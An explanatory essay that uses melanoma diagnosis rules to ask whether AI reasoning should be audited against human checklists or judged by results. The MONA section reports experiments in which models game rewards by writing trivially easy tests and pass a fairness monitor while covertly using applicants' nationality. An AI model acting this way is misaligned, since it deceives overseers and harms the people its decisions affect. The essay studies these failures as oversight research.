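# Should AI reasoning be audited against human decision rules that the AI may outperform?

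## The question, the melanoma rules and the terms

Melanoma is a cancer of the cells that give skin its colour. Surgeons can usually cure it if they remove it early, but an early melanoma can look much like an ordinary mole. Since the 1980s doctors and patients have therefore used short written rules to sort moles, and the ABCDE criteria are the best known. A decision rule like this turns a few observed features into a verdict, such as "refer this patient to a specialist". The rules miss some melanomas and raise many false alarms. AI systems now judge moles from photographs too, and some of them may be more accurate than the rules. The people who check such a system have to decide whether it should have to reason by the rules, whether its developers should train it on them, and whether an auditor should mark it down for departing from them. Melanoma is a convenient test case because the rules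 are short and public, and a pathologist can usually determine afterwards whether a mole was cancer, although pathologists disagree about borderline ones.

Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma from a photograph of a mole. The mole is 4 millimetres across, symmetrical and evenly brown, with a smooth edge. An auditor checking the AI's work applies the ABCDE criteria: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter above 6 millimetres, and evolution, which means change over time. A single photograph cannot show evolution, and the mole looks harmless on the other four criteria. What should the auditor conclude?

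The AI may well have made a mistake, perhaps by picking up on something in the photograph unrelated to the disease. But the dermatologist Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, points out that melanomas under 6 millimetres are usually neither asymmetrical nor multicoloured to the naked eye, and that in theory every melanoma starts out smaller than that. The mole in the photograph looks like many harmless moles and also like an early melanoma, and the four visible criteria cannot distinguish between the two.

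### Two rules for the naked eye

The ABCD criteria began as a teaching aid. Before the 1980s, according to Kittler, doctors recognised melanoma by gross signs such as ulceration and bleeding, and often found it at an advanced stage. In 1985 three dermatologists at New York University, Darrell Rigel, Robert Friedman and Alfred Kopf, proposed the simpler ABCD list. Rigel describes how they developed it in Dermatology Times' *40 Years of the ABCDs* (2026). The group showed 20 slides to senior colleagues, who recognised the melanomas at once but, when asked how, often could say only that the lesion "looked like a melanoma". Rigel and Friedman then put the visible signs into words as A, B and C, and Kopf suggested adding a measurement. About 95% of melanomas in the university's records were at least 6 millimetres across, so the group added D for diameter.

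So the experts' judgement came first, and the rule was an attempt to write some of it down, which may have been incomplete. The 6-millimetre figure also has a weakness, because the records included only melanomas that doctors had found, at a time when they tended to find them late.

The list was meant for both laypeople and health professionals. In 2004, the review *Early diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma* considered the evidence that melanomas of 6 millimetres or less exist. It found no good case for lowering the diameter limit and instead added the E, for "evolving". This makes the list more sensitive to small cancers, but only for someone who knows the mole's history. Kittler notes that patients' memories help but are not perfectly reliable. *Thin and in situ melanoma* (2026), a review for dermatologists, adds that change may occasionally be the only sign of an early tumour. Change may therefore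 be the most important criterion for the 4-millimetre mole, but the photograph cannot show it.

ABCDE also has no built-in score. It is a memory aid and doesn't specify how many of its criteria a mole must meet to be suspicious. An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer from it has to choose that number first.

The other naked-eye rule, the Glasgow seven-point checklist, does have a score. Rona MacKie introduced it in the mid-1980s to help doctors who were not dermatologists, and a 1989 revision divided its items into major and minor ones. Kittler writes that the checklist, like the ABCD criteria, was based on the judgement of expert clinicians and was not derived statistically. General practitioners in the UK now find the weighted version in *Suspected cancer*, a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Change in size, irregular shape and irregular colour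 score 2 points each. A largest diameter of 7 millimetres or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score 1 point each. Under the guideline, doctors should refer patients with a total of 3 or more for suspected melanoma.

From the photograph alone, the 4-millimetre mole scores 0. If the patient says it has grown, it scores 2, which is still too low for a referral. If the patient says it also itches, it scores 3 and the doctor should refer. The same photograph can therefore lead to either decision, depending on whether the mole has grown and whether it itches, which nobody can tell by looking at the picture.

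NICE also advises doctors to refer when dermoscopy, an examination through a lit magnifier, suggests melanoma, and to consider referral for any lesion that suggests nodular melanoma, a subtype that may have no pigment. Neither recommendation mentions a checklist score, so a doctor can refer a patient whose mole scores below the 3 points that call for a referral, even if it scores 0. An auditor who marks the AI wrong because the mole scored 0 is applying the checklist more strictly than NICE does.

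The checklist's wording has also changed. *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist* (Congdon and Davis, 2023) compares its successive versions. A 1990 version gave 2 points for *change* in shape and *change* in colour, whereas NICE gives them for *irregular* shape and colour. A mole can be irregular for decades without changing, so the two versions can produce different results for the same patient.

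### Two rules for the dermatoscope

A dermatoscope is a hand-held, lighted lens that magnifies the skin about ten times. With a film of oil or disinfectant on the skin, it shows structures that the naked eye cannot see. Specialists had described dozens of these structures by the end of the 1980s, and beginners found them hard to learn. Wilhelm Stolz and colleagues in Germany responded with a short score, which they called the ABCD rule of dermatoscopy. They analysed 31 features in 157 patients with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses and found that four features were enough to classify more than 92% of the lesions correctly.

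Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, give the formula:

score = 1.3 × A + 0.1 × B + 0.5 × C + 0.5 × D

A is the number of axes, from 0 to 2, along which the lesion is asymmetrical. To find B, the doctor divides the lesion into eight segments and counts those in which the pigment stops abruptly at the edge. C is how many of six colours are present. D is how many of five structures are present (a pigment network, dots, globules, streaks and homogeneous areas). One melanoma in the study was asymmetrical in one axis and had five abrupt segments, four colours and four structures, so its score was 1.3 + 0.5 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 5.8. The rule classifies a lesion that scores above 5.45 as melanoma. A lesion that scores between 4.75 and 5.45 counts as suspicious, and the researchers advised removing it.

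The letters are the same as in the naked-eye list but have different meanings. D does not measure diameter, so a 4-millimetre mole can score as high as a large one. Border adds little to the score, since an abrupt edge in all eight segments adds 0.8 points, less than asymmetry in a single axis.

Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues also developed a seven-point checklist. According to *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019), it gives 2 points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels, and 1 point each for irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. The weights came from data. A feature earned 2 points if its odds ratio (a measure of how strongly it was associated with melanoma) was above 5, according to the *Seven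 Point Checklist* entry in dermoscopedia, an online reference work. The usual cut-off for suspicion is 3 points, though a later simplified version needs only one of the seven features. Argenziano's list has the same number of items, weights and usual threshold as the Glasgow list, but the two lists share no items.

Researchers mix these rules up. *Diagnosing malignant melanoma in ambulatory care*, a review of 24 melanoma rules by Harrington, Clyne and colleagues, defines the D of the dermoscopic ABCD rule as a diameter greater than 6 millimetres, which is the naked-eye criterion. Its abstract also gives the threshold of the dermoscopic seven-point checklist as 1, while its results section reports that 17 of 18 studies used 3. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* (Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI against a dermatologist and a non-expert. Its version of the ABCDE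 rule combines dermoscopic and naked-eye criteria, with Stolz's abrupt pigment edge under B and the naked-eye diameter under D. The confusion may also have reached official advice. Congdon and Davis report that NICE relied on two studies when it recommended the naked-eye checklist, and that one of them centred its conclusion on the dermoscopic version.

A published figure for "the ABCD rule" may describe how well a specialist performs with a dermatoscope, while the person auditing an AI has an ordinary photograph and a list meant for the public.

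### Measuring a rule

Suppose a clinic applies the weighted seven-point checklist to 1,000 moles and later learns which ones are melanomas. The counts here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Melanoma | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 3 or more | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Score below 3 | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, here 40 of 50 melanomas, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 760 of 950 harmless moles, also 80%. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everything examined, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

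A patient with a flagged mole wants to know how likely it is to be cancer. In this clinic, the chance is 40 in 230, or about 17%. That depends heavily on prevalence. If only 5 of the 1,000 moles were melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 4 correct flags and 199 false ones, and a flagged mole would have about a 2% chance of being cancer. A rule that performs respectably in a specialist clinic can therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms among the general public.

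The cut-point is the score at which the verdict changes from benign to suspicious. Lowering it catches more melanomas but also leads doctors to cut out more harmless moles. In the 1994 study by Nachbar and colleagues, 64 of 69 melanomas had a Stolz score above 5.45 and the other five scored between 4.75 and 5.45. A doctor who acts only on scores above 5.45 would miss those five, while one who acts from 4.75 would catch them. An AI that gives a probability of melanoma needs a cut-point too, and somebody has to choose it. Some disagreements between an AI and a rule may arise only because one has a more cautious cut-point.

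### Two kinds of oversight and three uses of a rule

Outcome-based oversight means judging or training an AI on whether its answers turn out right. In the example of the 4-millimetre mole, a surgeon removes the mole, a pathologist examines it under a microscope, and the auditor compares the pathologist's report with the AI's verdict. Process-based oversight means judging or training an AI on the steps it takes to reach an answer. For the same mole, the auditor reads the AI's reasoning and checks whether each step is sound.

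An audit of an AI's reasoning and a check on its outcomes can give different results. An AI that calls a mole cancerous because a doctor has circled it in pen may be right about that mole, and it would pass a check on outcomes even though its reasoning is worthless. An AI that works carefully through A, B, C and D and clears a small melanoma has followed the approved steps but reached the wrong answer.

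A rule audit checks an AI's reasoning or its verdict against a human decision rule. It can be process-based oversight if the auditor looks at the reasoning. An audit that compares only the verdicts is harder to classify, because it shows whether the AI agrees with the rule, which can also be wrong, but not how the AI reached its verdict or whether the mole is a melanoma.

Arguments about rule audits also tend to conflate three uses of a rule. First, the rule can be a constraint, so that the AI may not issue a verdict the rule does not support. An AI under a strict constraint inherits the rule's blind spots, though it might apply the rule more consistently than a busy doctor would. Second, the rule can be a training target, with developers rewarding the AI for reasoning through the criteria or for reaching the same verdict. The finished system can still depart from the rule in a given case,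 but the training may have changed what it learned to look for. Third, the rule can serve as an alarm. The AI can then reason in any way, and a person reviews the cases where its verdict differs from the rule's.

An objection to one of these uses may matter little for another. The ABCDE criteria overlook small melanomas, which is a serious problem if the criteria serve as a constraint, because the AI would have to overlook those melanomas too. If the criteria serve as an alarm, the same defect mostly wastes reviewers' time, as long as reviewers do not simply side with the rule.

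Some people would require the rule. They want the AI to be constrained or trained to reason by criteria that human experts can read and check, and they would reject its verdict on the 4-millimetre mole unless those criteria supported it. Others would judge by results. They want to know how often the AI has been right about moles like this one, and they do not mind if its reasoning looks nothing like a dermatologist's. A third group would use the rule only to prompt a review. They would send the photograph to a dermatologist, who can ask the patient whether the mole has changed, and they would not count the AI's disagreement with the rule as an error before that review.

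## The case for making AI reason by human rules

People who want an AI to reason by human criteria can accept that the criteria are imperfect. They worry more that developers who judge an AI only by its results may end up rewarding something other than good diagnosis, and may not notice in time. The best-known version of this argument is about AI in general rather than medicine. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made it in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant.

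The essay places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. At the process-based end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each one directly. People already trust some work because they understand the reasoning behind it. For example, archaeologists are fairly confident about the age of the first stone tools because they can reason about the sediment around them, although nobody can look up the answer.

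### Ought's argument

The argument begins with how developers score an AI's results. Nobody can write down everything they want from an AI, so developers reward a stand-in, such as a user's rating. These stand-ins, in Ought's words, "don't fully distinguish 'things seem good' from 'things are good.'" A weak system may be unable to exploit the difference, but a more capable one may find it easier to raise its score by corrupting the measurement than by doing the work, and training will then push it to do so. In a melanoma clinic, the stand-in might be agreement with doctors' recorded diagnoses, and an AI could score well by learning the doctors' habits, including their mistakes.

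Many important tasks also produce results too late to learn from. Ought mentions forecasts over several decades, government policy and research on AI safety. It proposes breaking a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that people can demonstrate or comment on each one. Otherwise, Ought warns, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations, and will lag behind where people most need help. Melanoma diagnosis sometimes gives quick feedback, because a pathologist can examine a mole soon after a surgeon removes it. But if the AI clears a mole and it stays on the patient's skin, a mistake may take years to show.

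The essay's last argument is that developers who start with separate, understandable parts can usually raise the overall score by tuning all the parts together. The parts then lose their individual meanings, and it is hard to go back. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore wanted researchers to learn how to build process-based systems early, before outcome-based systems became entrenched.

Ought's researchers acknowledged in their essay that training a whole system on its final results would nearly always give a better score on any one measure. They also noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained on results had replaced more structured ones and performed much better. They hoped that a process-based system might keep itself understandable by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts. A commenter on the essay at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety,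 doubted this because the people running such a system would still be under pressure to tune everything for the final score. The commenter thought that if separate parts survived, it would more likely be because developers can reuse them cheaply.

The worry about gaming is the part of this argument most relevant to medicine. The worry about lock-in is the least relevant, because a one-page checklist will still be available whichever AI a clinic buys.

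### Approving each step in advance

Readable steps do not guarantee a readable process, since an AI can do a great deal of computation between written steps. A later version of process-based supervision lets the AI think for as long as it likes before it proposes a step, and nobody has to follow that thinking. An overseer then judges whether the proposed step looks like a good idea. Training rewards the AI based only on that judgement, not on what happens when someone carries out the step. The AI therefore gains nothing in training by proposing a step that would work only in a way the overseer did not foresee.

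Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The difference from the ordinary kind lies in what each action has to maximise:

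ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The AI is short-sighted under MONA because later rewards do not count towards the current step. Any planning ahead has to come from the overseer's estimate.

In the main experiment, a language model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy, then programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward and wrote better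 programs. Both methods scored each step in the same way, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

A second experiment comes closer to a rule audit. The model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality in the rewrite, and then decided from the rewrite alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions scored higher than they could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance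 dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA showed no such drop.

This is good evidence that gaming can happen, though only in small, artificial settings that the researchers designed to bring it out. It is weaker evidence for auditing an AI against a rule, because the loan monitor was a kind of rule audit, and the ordinarily trained model passed it while breaking the rule. MONA worked because it removed the reward for getting round the monitor.

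MONA also deals only with gaming that takes more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that their programming model could still cheat within a single step, by writing the expected answers into its program. An AI that gives a verdict on one photograph takes only one step, so MONA would add little. It would matter more for an AI that decides which questions to ask a patient, writes up the answers and then makes a diagnosis from its own notes.

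The method can also rule out good steps, because an overseer cannot approve a step without seeing why it is good. The researchers doubt that MONA could have produced "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they judged the method unnecessary for the AI systems of the day and recommended closer monitoring instead. They expected MONA to become useful once AI could game its rewards in ways that people could not detect.

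### Experiments on mathematics problems

Mathematics is convenient for comparing feedback on final answers with feedback on each step of the working, because researchers can check both. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They started from one language model and trained it in different ways.

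In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained the model on those with the right final answer, regardless of the reasoning, and repeated the cycle. In the version that relied most on process, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The researchers then measured how often each model got the final answer wrong. They also asked human raters to identify solutions that reached the right answer but contained a wrong step.

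| Training | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models were about equally good at reaching the answer, but the one trained on final answers used faulty reasoning more often. One of its solutions included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed, so the gap in reasoning errors is less certain than it appears in the table. The error rate ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% for the model trained on final answers and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the other, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

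The researchers also trained a separate model to judge solutions, using only labels that marked each final answer right or wrong. The model's judgements of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. When the researchers used this model both in training and to choose among finished solutions, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, so people did not have to mark every step to get mostly sound steps.

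In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards sound steps. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting this in other fields, where bad behaviour can produce a good score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into giving high ratings. They generally advise rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and rewarding the process where it doesn't.

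The researchers report another result that bears on medicine. When they let the models decline to answer the 30% of questions on which the judge had least confidence, the rate of wrong answers fell about fivefold for models that had learned from human solutions, but only about threefold for the model that had learned from final answers. They suggest that sound working may make doubtful answers easier to identify, though they did not test that explanation.

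The next well-known experiment favoured step-by-step feedback more clearly. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training AI systems that look up documents as they reason, credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that independent checks on each step improve mathematical reasoning. Their 2023 experiment used harder problems, from a collection called MATH. A system trained on step labels solved 78% of a representative sample and clearly outperformed one trained on final answers. The experiment required 800,000 human labels for individual steps.

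Current models are far stronger than any of these models, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. But the finding that a model can learn to reach right answers by wrong reasoning is still the best experimental support for checking a model's reasoning steps.

### Do step-by-step rewards teach more?

It seems obvious that an AI should learn more from a mark on every step than from a single mark at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the advantage is limited. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total score. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, and then uses them to predict how well a new strategy would do. With high probability, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

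H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage and is large if the new strategy often takes steps that are rare in the records. For instance, if no recorded consultation includes a question about itching, the records cannot show whether that question is worth asking.

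For a given accuracy, this bound requires the number of records, n, to grow with the cube of the number of steps, H. An attempt with twice as many steps may therefore need eight times as many records. That is much more data, but the growth is polynomial, meaning that n grows as a fixed power of H. Researchers had feared exponential growth, in which every extra step multiplies the number of records needed.

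The proof assumes that the total score is the sum of the true step rewards, that the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is a problem for language models that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Each new word continues everything written before it, so almost every situation is unique and C can become enormous. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing one common training method. The theorem also concerns existing records. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that has to explore for itself. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores in many settings, but also constructed a two-step problem in which learning from final scores alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

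The theorem therefore weakens one argument for process-based training, that learning from results must be hopelessly inefficient. It does not address Ought's worry about gaming, because it assumes that the final score measures what people want. It also does not support rewarding an AI for following a checklist, because the step rewards in the theorem add up to the true outcome, whereas the total points for mentioning a mole's asymmetry, border and colour do not show whether it is a melanoma.

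Jia and colleagues also show that developers can derive good step rewards from results by measuring how much each step improves the expected final score compared with what the AI would usually do. Supporters of MONA would object, because when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval in their loan experiment on simulated results, the model went back to smuggling in nationality.

### A clinical test

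The demand for recognisable reasoning also arises in medicine. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) define "critical symptoms" as findings that are enough for a clinician to make a positive diagnosis at once. They ask whether an AI also relies on these symptoms when they are present. If it does not, they argue, even a correct positive diagnosis "may be clinically disputable".

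Their method looks for the smallest sets of facts about a patient that guarantee the model's verdict, whatever the patient's other features. Logicians call such a set an abductive explanation, and one verdict can have several. The method doesn't depend on the AI's own account of its reasoning.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that clinicians treat growth together with an irregular shape as critical for melanoma. A simple model flags any mole that has both of those features, and also any mole that is both large and irregularly coloured. A patient has a mole with all four features. There are then two sufficient reasons for the model's verdict:

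- growth and irregular shape
- large size and irregular colour

Under Sonna and Grastien's strict test, every sufficient reason must include the critical symptoms. The model fails because size and colour alone would have been enough. The researchers recognised that this test could penalise a model for detecting something extra, so they proposed a relaxed version, which the model passes, requiring only one sufficient reason that includes the critical symptoms. They suggest that clinicians could also use the relaxed test to try out hypotheses about patients who have no critical symptoms.

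The researchers applied the strict test to three simple models, using public data on breast tumours and heart disease. All of the models gave the expected positive verdict in every critical case, but not always for the reasons the test requires. On the breast data, even the best model relied on the critical features as required in only about 14% of those cases. On the heart data, the models failed the test in roughly 6% to 14% of cases.

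The percentages themselves mean little, because no clinician supplied the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations of features that never occurred in a patient without the disease, and they say clinicians would need to validate such combinations. The breast cancer results may also have the labels reversed, since the paper counts 357 positive diagnoses, which is the number of benign tumours in that widely used dataset.

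The idea behind the test is still useful because it suggests a milder way to require a rule. Clinicians make a positive diagnosis when they find a critical symptom, but only gather more evidence when they don't. An AI required to respect critical symptoms could not ignore a mole with obvious warning signs, but it could still flag the symmetrical 4-millimetre mole, which has none. The ABCDE criteria do much more harm if an auditor also requires the AI to clear every mole that lacks the signs.

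### Reasons that people can challenge

A rule might make an AI's decisions easier to challenge even if it didn't make them more accurate. Suppose a doctor declines to refer a patient because the mole scores 2 on the NICE checklist, one point short of the threshold for referral. The patient can reply that the mole also itches, which adds the missing point. If an AI reports only that the chance of melanoma is 2%, the patient has nothing specific to correct.

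Shared rules also help establish who is responsible for a mistake. When a clinic misses a melanoma, an investigator can work out whether the doctor scored the mole wrongly or scored it correctly under a rule that doesn't catch such cases. A scoring error calls for better training or supervision of the doctor, while a gap in the rule is a reason for NICE to reconsider it. An investigator who has only an AI's verdict may be unable to tell rare bad luck from a fault that will affect many more patients.

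These advantages are serious, and they do not depend on the rule being the most accurate method available. A patient may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate decision that someone can explain and correct. But a clear explanation is little comfort to a patient whose small melanoma the rule missed, and it is hard to say how much accuracy to give up when the disease can kill.

The advantages also depend on the stated reasons being the real ones. A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the answer. In the loan experiment, an applicant could have read the whole rewritten application and found no mention of nationality, which the model was using. A rejected applicant who disputed the comments about disposable income would have missed the real reason.

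People can challenge a reason even if it doesn't come from an established rule. For example, an AI might point to a structure at the edge of a mole and report how often moles with that structure had turned out to be cancer. A dermatologist could check whether the structure was there, and a statistician could check the figure.

### From sound steps to a fixed checklist

Anyone arguing that an AI should be required to use the melanoma rules has to show both that people should check the AI's steps and that those steps should follow the rules. Most of the work on process-based oversight supports only the first claim.

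In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, annotators marked a step as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. Annotators had a reference solution, but the model did not have to follow it. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step-by-step checking beyond mathematics, uses similar standards. A good step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before and a reasonable way to approach the problem. It may lead in an unhelpful direction, provided the approach is logical. Ought's essay gives a sample procedure for reviewing medical studies and calls it "far from a great process". Ought wanted procedures that people could understand and improve.

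On a stricter reading of MONA, a developer could in principle use the seven-point checklist, since Farquhar and colleagues say that the approval could come from a formula written in advance. But they think that approving only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, though very safe, is probably too restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. They expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step looks. By that standard, an auditor could approve an AI's reason for flagging the 4-millimetre mole even though the reason appears nowhere in ABCDE.

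A step in diagnosis is also less certain than a step in mathematics. If x + 2 = 5, then x = 3, whatever anyone learns later. But "this mole is small and symmetrical, so it is probably harmless" may be a sensible inference only until the patient adds that the mole has doubled in size since spring. Diagnostic criteria only correlate with disease. In the invented clinic with 1,000 moles, only about 17% of those that scored 3 or more were melanomas. A doctor who refers a patient because a mole scored 3 is applying the guideline correctly, but concluding from that score that the mole is a melanoma would be wrong most of the time.

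*PRO-Step* observes that research on step rewards still concentrates on formal reasoning, where people can check a step by logic. Researchers have begun to extend it to other fields. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, cites systems for scientific and medical tasks, and other developers train medical models on clinical guidelines. But *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), discussing AI agents, notes that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and developers have to estimate that from eventual results. The same applies to melanoma criteria. An auditor can see from a photograph that a mole has an irregular border, but needs records of past diagnoses to know how much that should count. Process-based oversight in medicine therefore needs outcomes, even if it doesn't use them to judge each case.

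Step rewards can also be gamed. Developers usually produce them on a large scale by training a second model to judge the steps, and that model makes mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that an AI trained directly on such judgements can learn to exploit those mistakes without reasoning any better. This weakens the contrast in Ought's essay between outcome measures that an AI can game and a process that is safe by design.

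The best argument for a fixed checklist over an overseer's free judgement is that a checklist is harder to game. An AI that needs an overseer's approval has an incentive to make its steps sound convincing, and a tired or inexpert overseer may accept a fluent but bad argument. A checklist leaves less room for persuasion because eloquence doesn't change the number of points a mole scores. The AI could still misreport what it sees, for instance by describing an irregular border as smooth, so someone would have to compare its description with the mole.

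## The case for judging AI by its results

A checklist that gives the wrong answer is little help to a patient, even though it may be harder to game than an overseer's approval. People who would judge an AI by its results want to know how often each method has been right. Researchers have compared experts with simple formulas in this way for about a century, and the experts have seldom been more accurate.

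### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making practical predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release or whether shock therapy would relieve a patient's depression. In what Meehl called clinical judgment, an expert of any profession thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. An actuarial method combines the facts by a fixed formula based on recorded outcomes, much as an insurer works out a premium. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl asked which method predicts more accurately when there are only a few possible outcomes and both use the same data.

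The question is only how to combine facts after they are collected. A formula can include an expert's impressions, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn. In a melanoma clinic, a dermatologist could decide whether a mole's border is irregular, and a formula could determine how much weight to give that judgment.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe two conditions for a fair comparison between an expert and a formula. Both should have the same information, because otherwise one may do better only because it had more. The formula should also be shown to work on new cases, unless it is too simple, or its sample too large, for luck to matter. A researcher who tries enough formulas on the same 50 patients will find one that fits them by chance, and it will do worse on the next 50. An AI can likewise do well on the photographs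 it was trained on without having learned much about melanoma.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published what may be the earliest comparison of this kind, on men whom Illinois had released on parole. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job. Each favourable fact earned one point, and Burgess predicted success for men with at least ten points. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Recht gives these figures for how often each kind of prediction turned out right:

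| | Predictions of success | Predictions of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives a somewhat different account of the study, in which three psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the count did and failure much worse. In both accounts, the count produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could leave cases undecided. That should have helped the psychiatrists, since they could skip the hardest cases.

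In 1965, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied a task closer to medical diagnosis. Twenty-nine judges tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Goldberg's rule combined a few of the scores with equal weights. Across the 861 cases, the rule was right 70% of the time and the average judge 62%, according to a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl in *Science*.

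A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, helps explain where experts go wrong. Pathologists looked at slides of patients' tissue, rated nine features and then rated overall severity. According to Dawes and colleagues, the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had picked out useful information but lost it when they combined the features in their heads.

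Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical procedure. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to business failures and football results. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap had some practical importance, such as 60% correct against 50%. The mechanical procedure did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. More experienced experts did little better against the procedures than novices did. Recht cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians.

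Nearly half of Grove and Meehl's studies were ties between experts and formulas. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because a formula usually costs less. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, so the comparison favoured the experts. Grove and Meehl hoped to find some field in which experts reliably won, but the eight studies that experts did win had nothing obvious in common.

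Dawes and colleagues mention some exceptions in medicine. In one study, an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the two did not have the same information. A later version, APACHE-III, beat doctors' judgement. Unequal information could also affect the comparison for the 4-millimetre mole. A dermatologist who asks whether it has grown may do better than an AI with only a photograph, and the AI might catch up if given the patient's answer.

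### Why simple formulas did well

One reason is consistency. A doctor may give a mole's colour great weight in the morning and less in the afternoon, while a formula uses the same weights all day. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) went back to the data from the 29 judges to find out when a mathematical model of a judge would predict better than the judge. As Grove and Meehl describe the method, Goldberg found the equation that best reproduced each judge's ratings, then used the equation's output instead of those ratings. For every judge, the equation came closer to the patients' actual diagnoses than the judge did. The equations applied the judges' own weights more consistently, without adding any knowledge about psychosis.

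A formula's weights often matter little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed evidence that a formula may outperform experts even if its weights were not fitted to the data. If most of the facts support the same conclusion, sensible weightings tend to rank the cases in much the same order. Grove and Meehl nevertheless found that formulas with fitted weights did best overall.

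Experts often reply that they see patterns a weighted sum cannot capture. For example, an irregular border might mean much more in a mole that has recently changed than in one that has not. Dawes and colleagues report that researchers looked for this skill by splitting an expert's judgements into the part a weighted sum could reproduce and the consistent part that remained. Only the first part had any relation to the outcomes.

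But Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reached a different result on the psychosis and neurosis problem. Earlier researchers had found some accuracy in the judges' ratings that a weighted sum could not explain. Ganzach worked out the rules behind it and showed that a richer model could use these rules, which simple formulas missed, to help predict the real diagnoses.

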